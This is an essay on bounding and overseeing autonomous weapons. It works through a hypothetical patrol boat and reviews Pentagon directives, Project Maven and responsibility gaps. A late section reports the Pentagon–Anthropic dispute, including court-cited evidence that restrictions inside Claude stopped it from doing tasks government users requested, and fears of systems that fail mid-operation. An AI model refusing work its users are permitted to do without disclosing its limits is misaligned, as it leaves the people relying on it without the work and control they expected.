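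Giving the officer on shore more time to answer also means the boat must contact her earlier, when its images of an approaching vessel are least clear. If she needs a minute and the vessel is approaching at 15 metres a second, it will be 900 metres closer when she answers.

### When nobody can be asked

Jamming removes this fallback, and is likely to happen just when the situation is strange. The boat will then need a default action, even if that is only to drift, and somebody has to choose it beforehand. Scharre describes three settings for a vehicle that has lost contact. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets a person has already authorised, and does not use lethal force to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" vehicle may attack new targets it finds by itself.

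The name "fail-safe" promises too much. Each default for the patrol boat does harm in some circumstances:

| Default when the link fails | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Hold fire and stay | Raiders pass the boat, or sink it, and reach the merchant ships |
| Return to harbour | The route crosses a border or a truce line that moved overnight |
| Stop and drift | The current carries the boat into a minefield, or the enemy captures it |
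| Fire only if attacked | The software mistakes a distress flare for gunfire |
| Fire on any match in the zone | The crew of the launch is surrendering |

An enemy who knows the default can also trigger it. If every boat returns to harbour when it loses its link, the enemy can clear the strait by jamming the links.

This is the strongest objection to bounding, and I don't think it has a complete answer. It shows that even with an envelope, someone still has to make a judgement about unforeseen situations. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) sensibly concludes that policy should define what appropriate human judgement means throughout the process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. For the patrol boat, most of that judgement has to come before departure. A commander who knows tonight's truce line and tomorrow's convoy can choose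 a better default for this patrol than a designer could for all patrols.

The objection is also weaker for some systems than for others. A destroyer that holds fire may be lost with its crew, but an uncrewed boat has nobody on board. A navy can decide it would rather lose the boat than have it fire on the wrong vessel, provided the boat isn't the only thing protecting the merchant ships.

Jamming does not always cut a system off from everyone. Scharre expects capable forces to have some jam-resistant communications at short range and low data rates, so a person in a nearby vessel could still approve targets. At 10 kilobits a second, a compressed 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to send, which is fast enough for a decision about a tow but too slow for one about an incoming missile.

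Suppose, though, that no friendly vessel is near when the boat meets the tow. By default, the boat holds fire, stays 705 metres away, records what happens and keeps trying the radio. The fishermen are safe from its gun, which is the main thing the designers could hope to ensure. But if the launch is sinking, its crew may drown without help from the boat. The commander could have authorised the boat to release a life raft whenever it detects people near a disabled vessel, since wasting a raft on a false detection would do little harm. If the people were raiders, however, the boat would give them a raft and let them pass.

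### What the limits cost

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, warns in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that most proposed restrictions are likely to weaken national security and put more lives at risk. Whether he is right about a particular limit depends on what it prevents. Scharre measures this by damage potential, the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It rises with the weapon's power, speed of attack, ammunition and reach, and with the delay before anyone can intervene. Because identical systems can share a fault, Scharre adds up the potential damage across all the systems in operation.

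Suppose that the patrol boat can attack a vessel every two minutes and has ammunition for 20 attacks, and that the navy has 30 such boats. If all of them start to misidentify vessels, the worst case is:

| Arrangement | Wrong attacks per boat | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| An officer can stop the boat within four minutes | 2 | 60 |
| No link for six hours, no limit on attacks | 20 | 600 |
| No link for six hours, limit of one attack | 1 | 30 |

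On these figures, a boat that nobody can reach but that may attack only once is less dangerous than one under supervision. The limit also works even if nobody knows how likely the fault is, which is an advantage because such estimates are often poor. Scharre recalls that before the Challenger disaster, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

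Damage potential leaves out the harm from a system not acting. If five launches attack together and the boat may fire on only one, the other four get through. Scharre accepts that this harm can be decisive in missile defence, where an attack may arrive too fast for people to approve each shot. More than 30 countries have defences with automatic modes for that reason, mostly with people close enough to switch them off. Scharre finds the case for fully autonomous attack much less clear.

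A commander could limit the patrol boat to one attack on an ordinary night and five when she expects a raid. The higher limit raises the fleet's worst case from 30 wrong attacks to 150, which she might accept if a convoy were due and the fishing boats were in port.

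## Dividing the work between commanders, developers and machines

When a commander raises the patrol boat's limit from one attack to five, she accepts more danger to fishermen to better protect a convoy. Software could do much of the rest of the work in that decision, such as estimating how many raiders will come and how often the boat will misidentify a vessel. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, propose dividing decisions about the use of force in this way. They argue that a decision has several steps, so armed forces need not assign all of it to either people or algorithms.

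### Four steps

Their example is a pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles:

1. List the options. She can attack from close range, or from a distance, which is safer but less likely to succeed.
2. Define the outcomes. The attack destroys the missile system or fails, and she survives or dies, so there are four combinations.
3. Estimate the probability of each outcome under each option.
4. Put a value on each outcome, using one scale for military gains and for lives.

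Software would carry out steps 1 to 3, which include scenario mapping, with occasional human help. People would remain responsible for step 4, goal setting.

Suppose the software estimates that a close attack destroys the missile system with probability 0.8 and kills the pilot with probability 0.1. For a distant attack, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. If destroying the system is worth 100 points and the pilot's death subtracts *L* points, the close attack scores 80 − 0.1*L* and the distant one 50 − 0.01*L*. The close attack is better if *L* is below about 333. The choice therefore depends on *L*, which a person has to set even though the software supplies all the probabilities.

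DeWees and colleagues leave estimating probabilities to machines because people judge probabilities by how easily examples come to mind, and do badly with chains of events. If each of three stages succeeds nine times in ten, all three succeed only 73 per cent of the time. They admit that no pilot does such sums in the cockpit. But a machine can, and if commanders state their values beforehand, it can act at its own speed even when the commanders cannot be reached. DeWees and colleagues claim that this would reflect a leader's values better than the most carefully written rules of engagement or commander's intent.

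### What a carrier is worth

To show how a commander might state her values, DeWees and colleagues suppose that she assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without loss scores 1,000. Destroying two carriers and losing two fighters scores 2 × 1,000 − 2 × 500, which is also 1,000. If she strongly prefers one of these results, the points don't match her values and she should change them. This check is useful because most people can compare two concrete results more easily than they can choose point values.

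New values may not be enough, though. Suppose she would give up two fighters to destroy the first carrier but not to destroy the second, because the first threatens her landing force and the second is under repair. Let *c* be the value of destroying a carrier and *f* the value of a fighter. The first choice means that *c* is greater than 2*f*, and the second means that *c* is less than 2*f*. No pair of values satisfies both. She needs separate values for the two carriers, so somebody has to distinguish them in step 2.

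### Whether the steps separate

Step 2 already involves values, because DeWees and colleagues ask for the "relevant" outcomes, and what is relevant depends on what someone cares about. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million possible outcomes, so whoever builds the software has to leave most features out. The pilot example shows how easily they can leave out one that matters. None of its four outcomes mentions bystanders, although DeWees and colleagues include bystanders' lives among the things she must weigh in step 4. She can assign a value to those lives, but it applies to none of the four outcomes. A program that adds up points treats an unlisted outcome as worth zero, which is how a missing term reversed the decision in the earlier patrol boat example.

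Step 3 also requires choices about relevance. If 2 in every 100 waving crews on record turned out to be raiders, the software might report a 2 per cent chance that the crew under tow are raiders. But none of the crews on record was under tow, so somebody has to decide whether the comparison is fair.

DeWees and colleagues concede that machines need assumptions and starting points to generate options and outcomes, and that human imagination can help supply them. They treat such help as occasional, which is reasonable for a familiar kind of air strike, but in an unforeseen situation most of the work is supplying those assumptions and starting points.

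A commander could reduce the problem by going through the steps several times. The software would propose a list, and she would add to it, give each item a weight, look at the choices those weights imply and revise the weights. DeWees and colleagues recommend showing commanders realistic hypothetical choices for this purpose. This is a good way to prepare a patrol.

It is less convincing as an account of responsibility. DeWees and colleagues hold that ethical responsibility lies with the decision-maker to whom the trade-offs can be traced. If the commander sets her trade-offs at six in the evening and the boat applies them to the tow at three in the morning, she is responsible for a case she never saw, decided using a list that somebody else wrote.

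### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, take a similar division from economics, between prediction and judgement. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, and judgement means specifying payoffs, or what each result is worth. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so makes judgement more valuable, just as a fall in the price of bread increases demand for butter.

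They expect machines to replace people only where someone can specify the judgement in advance. In medicine, some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so a developer could link the two once and for all. The right treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, and a doctor has to judge each case. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how difficult the judgement is and how much data there is:

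| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined judgement | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

DeWees and colleagues compare estimating probabilities to long division and would leave it to machines. The top right cell is a problem for this view, because a machine with perfectly stated goals will still fire at the wrong vessel if it has too few examples to estimate the odds. The tow belongs in the bottom right cell, because the data are sparse and the judgement is also difficult.

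Lindsay took the argument further in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), which notes that full automation may be feasible if people can write a decision as "if X then Y" and have plenty of data for recognising X. Military decisions can seldom be written this way because military goals are ambiguous and disputed, and they change during a war. For example, a commander who assigns a value to a carrier on Monday may learn on Thursday that her government wants to negotiate.

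Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make people more important in war. Even junior soldiers would have to judge whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and whether acting on it serves the mission. Enemies would have more reason to attack that judgement with disinformation and moral controversy. Their economic reasoning is plausible, but it shows only that judgement becomes more valuable. Armed forces may still fail to provide it, as the staff cuts before the Minab strike suggest.

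The line between prediction and judgement has also become less clear, because some systems now predict judgements. Those in DARPA's In the Moment programme estimate how a particular medic would trade one value against another. Such a prediction may well be accurate, but it becomes the medic's decision only if she knows about it and adopts it.

### Recording decisions in advance

Some autonomous systems act too fast for a person to follow, and others do almost nothing for days, so the person watching loses concentration. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that a commander could take responsibility for both kinds of system by recording her decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive". Devitt borrows the idea from medicine, where patients have written advance care directives since the 1970s, stating, for example, whether doctors may resuscitate or tube-feed them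 when they can no longer decide for themselves.

A control directive would take shape roughly as follows:

1. The commander works with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and simulation experts.
2. They rehearse possible missions in a simulator, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people can follow each decision.
3. They write down the missions and conditions she authorises, the legal limits, her goals and her attitude to risk. They also record which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which she does.
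4. In use, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, acts within them and keeps a record for her to review.

This requires more of a commander than a list of trade-offs does. Devitt holds that a commander is responsible only if nobody has coerced or manipulated her, she has the relevant facts, and she can reason about hypothetical cases. A commander whose staff selected the facts she saw in order to get her signature would not meet these conditions.

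Rehearsal could also reveal unforeseen cases. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens if doing so would reveal its position. A commander who had discussed that question would be more likely to think of a tow. The time required depends on how many scenarios the team rehearses. At 20 minutes each, the 15 scenarios that cover every pair of settings in the earlier ten-feature example would take five hours, while all 59,049 combinations would take more than nine years of full-time work.

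Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that care directives have little connection with the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and earlier conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its decisions or depart from what they authorised.

That reply may suit a narrow task, but it does not help with the tow. In a hospital, a relative or doctor reads the directive and works out what the patient would have wanted in a case it does not mention. The patrol boat has nobody to do this, so its faithfulness to the text becomes the problem. The analogy is also weak on consent, because a patient accepts risks to herself, while a commander imposes them on fishermen who never agreed. Devitt points out that the commander still risks legal punishment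 and moral injury, the lasting distress of having done wrong. She therefore has a reason to take care, although the fishermen still have no say.

### The people between developers and commanders

Even a commander who states her values correctly depends on how developers use them. In the earlier design, firing on the towed launch scores 86 and waiting scores 52, not counting harm to the four fishermen. Suppose she subtracts 30 points for each civilian death. She expects firing to score 86 − 4 × 30 = −34, so the boat should wait. But the developers' list of outcomes covers civilian harm only as "civilian vessel hit", and they enter her 30 points there. Firing then scores 86 − 30 = 56, which is still higher than 52, so the boat fires.

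DeWees and colleagues mention decision-makers and technology developers, but neither group is well placed to notice this mistake. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue in *Integrators at war* that most discussions overlook the people who could notice it, whom they call integrators. Integrators fit a finished system into a military organisation and link its developers with its users. They may be project managers, lawyers, engineers or specialists in how people use machines. Müller and colleagues write about software that advises governments on whether to go to war, but a patrol boat needs the same integration work.

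*Integrators at War* (2025) includes two examples of what happens without integrators even when the technology itself is sound. In 2025, senior US officials discussed an impending attack in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. One official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic contact suggestion, so a journalist joined the group and read everything without anyone breaking the encryption. In 1942, the Japanese navy kept reusing the codeword AF for a place it planned to attack. According to the article's preprint, American forces broadcast a false report of a water shortage on Midway. A Japanese message then reported that AF was short of water, which identified Midway as the target.

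Müller and colleagues are sure that well-trained integrators would have caught the Signal problem. That is easy to say in hindsight, and they themselves describe why it might not have happened. Users such as ministers and generals can overrule or dismiss integrators, who may therefore keep quiet. Users also like things simple. When the US military tried out a planning tool in 2003, its users kept asking for one easy way to enter their instructions and avoided the richer method it offered. If an integrator adds too many checks, users may go back to an unapproved version.

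The preprint also compares what the three groups understand, based on its authors' professional experience rather than a survey. Developers tend to be weak on the purpose and politics of a system, while users are weak on interpreting its output. Integrators do better on most points but, like developers, are seriously weak on planning for what to do when the system fails. Müller and colleagues add that people who forget about integrators usually blame a failure on "design faults" or "user error", though neither phrase describes what happened to the 30 points.

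### The responsibility gap

If the boat kills the four fishermen, it may be hard to say who should be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the general problem in 2004 and named it the responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know and control what it does. But a machine that learns may act in ways neither could have predicted.

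Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007, and considered three candidates for blame after an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime:

- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. The more independently it chooses, the less they control what it does.
- The commander ordered its use, but it is unfair to blame her for choices that she could neither foresee nor control.
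- The machine made the choice, but nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since a just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths in it.

Several replies narrow the gap. Michael Schmitt answers that people still decide how to program a weapon and where to send it. A commander who sends it to a place where it cannot tell fishermen from sailors may be guilty of a crime, even though she did not choose the target. States are also responsible under the law of war for what their armed forces do, so they may owe the fishermen's families compensation even if no individual is guilty.

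Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the machine does. Signing one of Devitt's directives would come close to such an agreement. Agreeing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it, but a general who faced prison for the boat's mistakes would have a strong reason to inspect it before deploying it.

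These replies deal with most of the patrol boat case. The tow was foreseeable, so the designers' failure to provide for it looks like ordinary negligence. The responsibility gap remains where a signal of surrender was agreed only the night before, if everyone involved took reasonable care. But soldiers also kill people in accidents for which nobody is to blame, so Sparrow has to explain why such deaths are worse when a machine causes them.

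A similar gap in responsibility can arise even when a person makes every decision. Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, starts from the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers messages in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook, without understanding them. A commander who sees only symbols on a screen, and fires whenever one crosses a circle, is in much the same position. Hew argues that the commander is a moral agent only if she thinks about what the symbols mean and can check that they are true. If she cannot, responsibility might pass to those who designed or approved the system, but Hew knows of no established procedure for dividing it.

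Philosophers still dispute what Searle's story shows about minds, but Hew's two conditions are useful however that dispute is resolved. For example, the officer on shore who receives only the words "enemy launch" fails the second condition. The conditions are harder to apply to past events. Hew suspected that the control room of the USS Vincennes had reduced its crew to handling symbols, but found this extremely difficult to establish because nobody can observe what another person understands.

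### Blame for the nearest person

In practice, organisations usually find someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where much of the criticism fell on operators and pilots who had to make sense of a confusing machine.

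A later accident shows how blame can be divided between a developer and an operator. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software did not allow for pedestrians outside marked crossings and never correctly identified her. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

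The driver was at fault, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but the people who had left jaywalkers out of the software faced no criminal charge. An officer on shore with ten seconds to approve the boat's attacks could end up in the driver's position despite being much less at fault. In Devitt's view, soldiers in this position are not responsible for the decision, because their reduced role has left them without real understanding or control.

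### When a developer makes the soldier's decision

The law of war regulates certain decisions, such as whether an object is a lawful target. A soldier with a rifle makes that decision when he fires. The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that if a developer writes software to make the decision, part of it moves from the soldier to the developer, who decides earlier and for a whole class of cases.

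A developer may see the threshold for firing, for example, as a technical setting in step 3, but it fixes a trade-off that DeWees and colleagues reserve for commanders in step 4. Suppose hitting an enemy vessel scores *b*, hitting a fishing vessel by mistake scores −*c*, and holding fire scores zero. If the software puts the probability that a vessel is hostile at *p*, firing is worthwhile when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*). A developer who sets the threshold at 0.9 has therefore assumed that a mistaken attack is nine times as bad as a successful one is good. At 0.99 the factor is 99.

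When a decision moves from a commander to a developer, legal responsibility does not easily move with it. McFarland and Tim McCormack asked in 2014 whether developers could be liable for war crimes. One obstacle is that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and a developer may finish her work years before the conflict begins. She may also know nothing about the strait or its fishermen, and a commander still decides whether to send the boat there.

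A commander can take back part of the decision if developers calculate the threshold from her values. If she considers a mistaken attack 50 times as bad as a successful one is good, the threshold should be 50/51, or about 98 per cent. An integrator would then have to check that the software's probabilities are accurate in that strait. If only 90 per cent of the vessels it rates as 98 per cent likely to be hostile actually are, the boat will attack on much weaker evidence than she intended.

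## Who sets goals and lists situations in actual military projects

In a real navy, someone has to define the patrol boat's task, list the situations it must handle, test it in those situations and take responsibility for what it does. Armed forces assign these jobs in directives, contracts and checklists, and enough of the American documents are public to compare them.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

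The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. FAS reported at the time that it was meant to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Horowitz, whose office oversaw the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

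The Department of Defense divides the work among many offices:

- The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assesses what the forces need, and the military departments (such as the navy's) develop concepts for using the weapon.
- The departments test it. An under secretary oversees testing during development, and a separate director oversees testing in realistic operations.
- Senior officials approve certain weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them.
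- Commanders in the field must use the weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval.

Nobody has the explicit job of listing the situations. The closest thing to a list is the scope of a weapon's approval. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, so whoever seeks approval has to say what these are. For the patrol boat, the expected countermeasures might be jamming and decoys. If the enemy starts towing launches behind fishing vessels, that is arguably a new countermeasure, and the navy would need new approval to adapt the boat to it, but the rule doesn't help until somebody notices the towing.

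Under the directive, testers must show that weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", look for behaviour that nobody anticipated, and show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. Given the Go results, a good test team would include people whose only job is to make the boat fail, even by tactics that a navy would otherwise have no good reason to use. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but gives no acceptable failure rate, and it leaves officials to set minimum thresholds.

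It also requires an attack to stay within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. This is the bounded approach, so the boat would break off at the tow only if someone had made "no other vessel attached" one of the limits.

### Which weapons need senior approval

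Three officials have to agree at each stage: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the under secretary for research (before development) or for acquisition (before fielding). They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend an uncrewed vessel against objects such as missiles or drones while an operator supervises. A patrol boat whose gun only did that would qualify, but one that hunts launches across a zone would need review. The exemption is less clear when the enemy jams the operator's link, because the directive defines supervision by whether the weapon was designed to let the operator intervene and does not cover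 what happens if she loses that ability.

The acquisition rules must require staff to document why a weapon is exempt from review, and a working group advises the military departments if they ask. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it was still unclear who decides whether a weapon needs review. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how well the process works. The Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it by 2019. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) wrote in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* that nobody had yet put forward a weapon that required it. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons with DefenseScoop (2023). Congress has since passed a section on legal reviews and notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense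 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification may give legislators more information, but it does not make a review public.

### The update that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one quietly, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

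The memorandum defines a robust system as one that keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", and the president wants all national security AI to be robust. That comes close to asking for systems that can handle unforeseen situations, like the patrol boat that copes with the tow. The memorandum also orders new testing methods within 120 days and plans for a test range, but testers will still have to choose which conditions beyond the intended ones to try.

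Under the memorandum, commanders remain "responsible and accountable" for specific obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The clause does not specify who is responsible when a machine attacks the wrong vessel. It is narrower than summaries of the memorandum suggest. Nguyen and Horowitz, for example, introduce the memorandum as placing accountability for AI within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

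A Defense Department official gave a broader answer in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that responsibility for lawful use lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official added that the directive has always kept a human operator in the loop. This describes the directive poorly, because it never uses that phrase and a commander may exercise the human judgement it requires hours before the weapon fires.

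### Checklists for the people who build and buy

A directive for the whole Pentagon is too general for a project team to use in its daily work, so officials and researchers have written more practical guidance.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, published responsible AI guidelines in 2021 as worksheets for planning, development and deployment. Before work starts, the team has to define the task, choose a measure of success and a baseline to compare it with, and consider who might be harmed. It also has to name a "responsible mission owner" and plan how to withdraw the system if it goes wrong. The baseline is a particularly good idea because a team that has to beat the present method must first measure how often people fail.

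In 2023 the Pentagon's digital and AI office drew on these guidelines for an online responsible AI toolkit, which covers a project from the first idea to use. Teams write down their concerns, decide how to address them and keep watching for problems afterwards. It is unclear how much influence either document still has. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to adopt AI faster, and according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the department would reassess earlier restraints.

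CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, produced the longest list. Stumborg and colleagues collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents, including many written by opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them under 13 headings. The headings include the presence of protected people, the length and area of a mission, and whether testing covers the range of expected surroundings. Buyers can turn each question into a contract requirement, and commanders can go through the questions before an operation.

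Suppose one question is whether the boat can recognise people who are surrendering. Buyers would write "the system shall recognise people who are surrendering", and the manufacturer would have to show that it does. This is better than a vague principle because the manufacturer can fail to show it, but the testers still have to think of the tow. The list is also too long for a commander, who would need more than nine hours to go through it at one minute per question, so someone would have to shorten it for her.

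Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 (November 2024) calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army journal. It also calls for senior officers responsible for AI in the main defence organisations, and for teams to assess ethical risks.

The answers compare roughly as follows:

| Document | Who defines the task | Who lists the situations | Who tests | Who answers for the result |
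|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive | Joint Chiefs and military departments | Nobody by name; applicants state missions, surroundings, targets and countermeasures | Military departments, with two offices overseeing | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take care |
| Defense Innovation Unit guidelines | Project team | Project team, by thinking through possible harms | Project team | A named mission owner |
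| Pentagon toolkit | Project team | Project team, as written concerns | Project team and testers | Department personnel, under its ethical principles |
| Stumborg and colleagues | Acquisition staff | Staff and commanders, starting from 565 questions | Testers, covering the expected surroundings as far as practicable | A human at all times, not further specified |
| UK publication 936 | Project team | Project team, in a risk assessment | Project team | Human chain of command, with senior officers for AI |

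The projects are weakest in the third column, which covers who lists the situations. If anyone does, it is mostly the people who build or buy the system, so the tests can only be as good as their list. A mission owner who signs for the result may not know what the team left out. The navy could fix part of this cheaply by paying someone from outside the project, who knows the strait and its fishermen, to add to the list and the tests.

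Programmers have a clearer duty than most. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction, which took effect in September 2026, makes developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI writes for them. A person must approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. These rules cover faults in the program but not gaps in its specification.

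### Project Maven, from labels to targets

Project Maven is the best-known case of these jobs in practice. It is not an autonomous weapon. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team under the Pentagon's intelligence office and gave it a first task, to help analysts who could not keep up with video from drones over Iraq and Syria. The early steps were:

1. The team chose 38 classes of object for the software to find, according to Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the work.
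2. People marked such objects by hand in more than 150,000 images, from which the software learned.
3. In December 2017 the team sent the first version to analysts in the Middle East.
4. Engineers then spent the first days adjusting it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, explained that a new place might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that the training videos had not shown.

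The fourth step is a clear case of distribution shift. The team was able to handle it well because mistakes did little harm. An analyst who sees a goat labeled "person" ignores the label, and an engineer corrects the software that evening. It would be unacceptable for an armed patrol boat to make mistakes for five days while adapting to a new strait.

Maven's purpose then grew. By early 2024, US Central Command was using it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, with people checking its suggestions. Bloomberg reported that year that soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. Later versions may well be better, but the drop in snow shows how much one unlisted condition can reduce accuracy.

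The early public accounts describe the task clearly but give much less detail about who chose the 38 classes, what labellers did with doubtful images, and what level of confidence the software required before showing an analyst a result. For the later system, it is unclear what the error rate is in use and who decided that a tool for searching video was fit for planning strikes. The accounts of the Minab strike are unresolved, and they also leave unclear who was supposed to check what.

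Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only proposes targets to people probably needs no senior review, even if they accept nearly everything it proposes. CSIS suggests treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a single weapon system. That would bring such programs under review, along with a great deal of ordinary planning software.

### When the supplier sets a limit

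Google worked on Maven's video software but let its contract expire after employees protested in 2018. A supplier that leaves no longer helps decide how the military uses its products. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with a supplier that wanted to stay and keep some limits on that use.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use the models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. When negotiations failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

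Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also held that people should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV. The claim about reliability is empirical, and a developer is in a good position to know where its model fails. But a company has no special authority on who should decide to use force.

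The Pentagon's argument is about the chain of command. It says the government should decide on any use the law permits, and that a model with hidden limits may stop working in the middle of an operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the appeals court cited evidence that restrictions inside Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and that the Pentagon and Anthropic had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The court thought it reasonable to worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

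The courts have divided:

- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing business with it.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.
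- Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress passed the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, and not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

After the second ruling, Anthropic was considering a request to the full appeals court, and the panel appears to have delayed the effect of its decision. According to reports, neither ruling decides whether the models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

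A commander most needs to know about a limit beforehand. She can plan around the boat's software never firing without a person's approval, but if she first learns of that restriction during a raid, the refusal is itself an unforeseen situation. A supplier could address much of this concern by stating every restriction in writing and letting the navy test for it. That would not settle whether the supplier or the government has final authority over the software. The White House has sided with the government. Its memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable a system on which troops depend, or materially change it without approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, with waivers of up to a year.

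The two sides also need to agree on what their terms mean. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A contract that bans "fully autonomous weapons" might or might not cover a boat that fires by itself only when jamming has cut its communications link.

### AI that starts the action

According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes an expected shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for obeying the law of war. In the four-step division, they would still set the goals, while the machine would propose and begin actions.

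The two arrangements differ when the person is too busy to judge every attack. Suppose the boats under one officer produce 60 possible attacks an hour and she needs two minutes to judge each, so she can judge only 30. The other 30 don't happen if she has to start each attack, but they go ahead without her if she only monitors. The first arrangement may let raiders through, and the second may kill people whom nobody has looked at. A commander could have good reasons for choosing either, but ought to know which one is in place.

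The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says such systems need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US special operations forces, told a conference that he could imagine AI choosing targets, but that people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended, AP reported. The updated directive would have to assign the job of working out how to earn that confidence.

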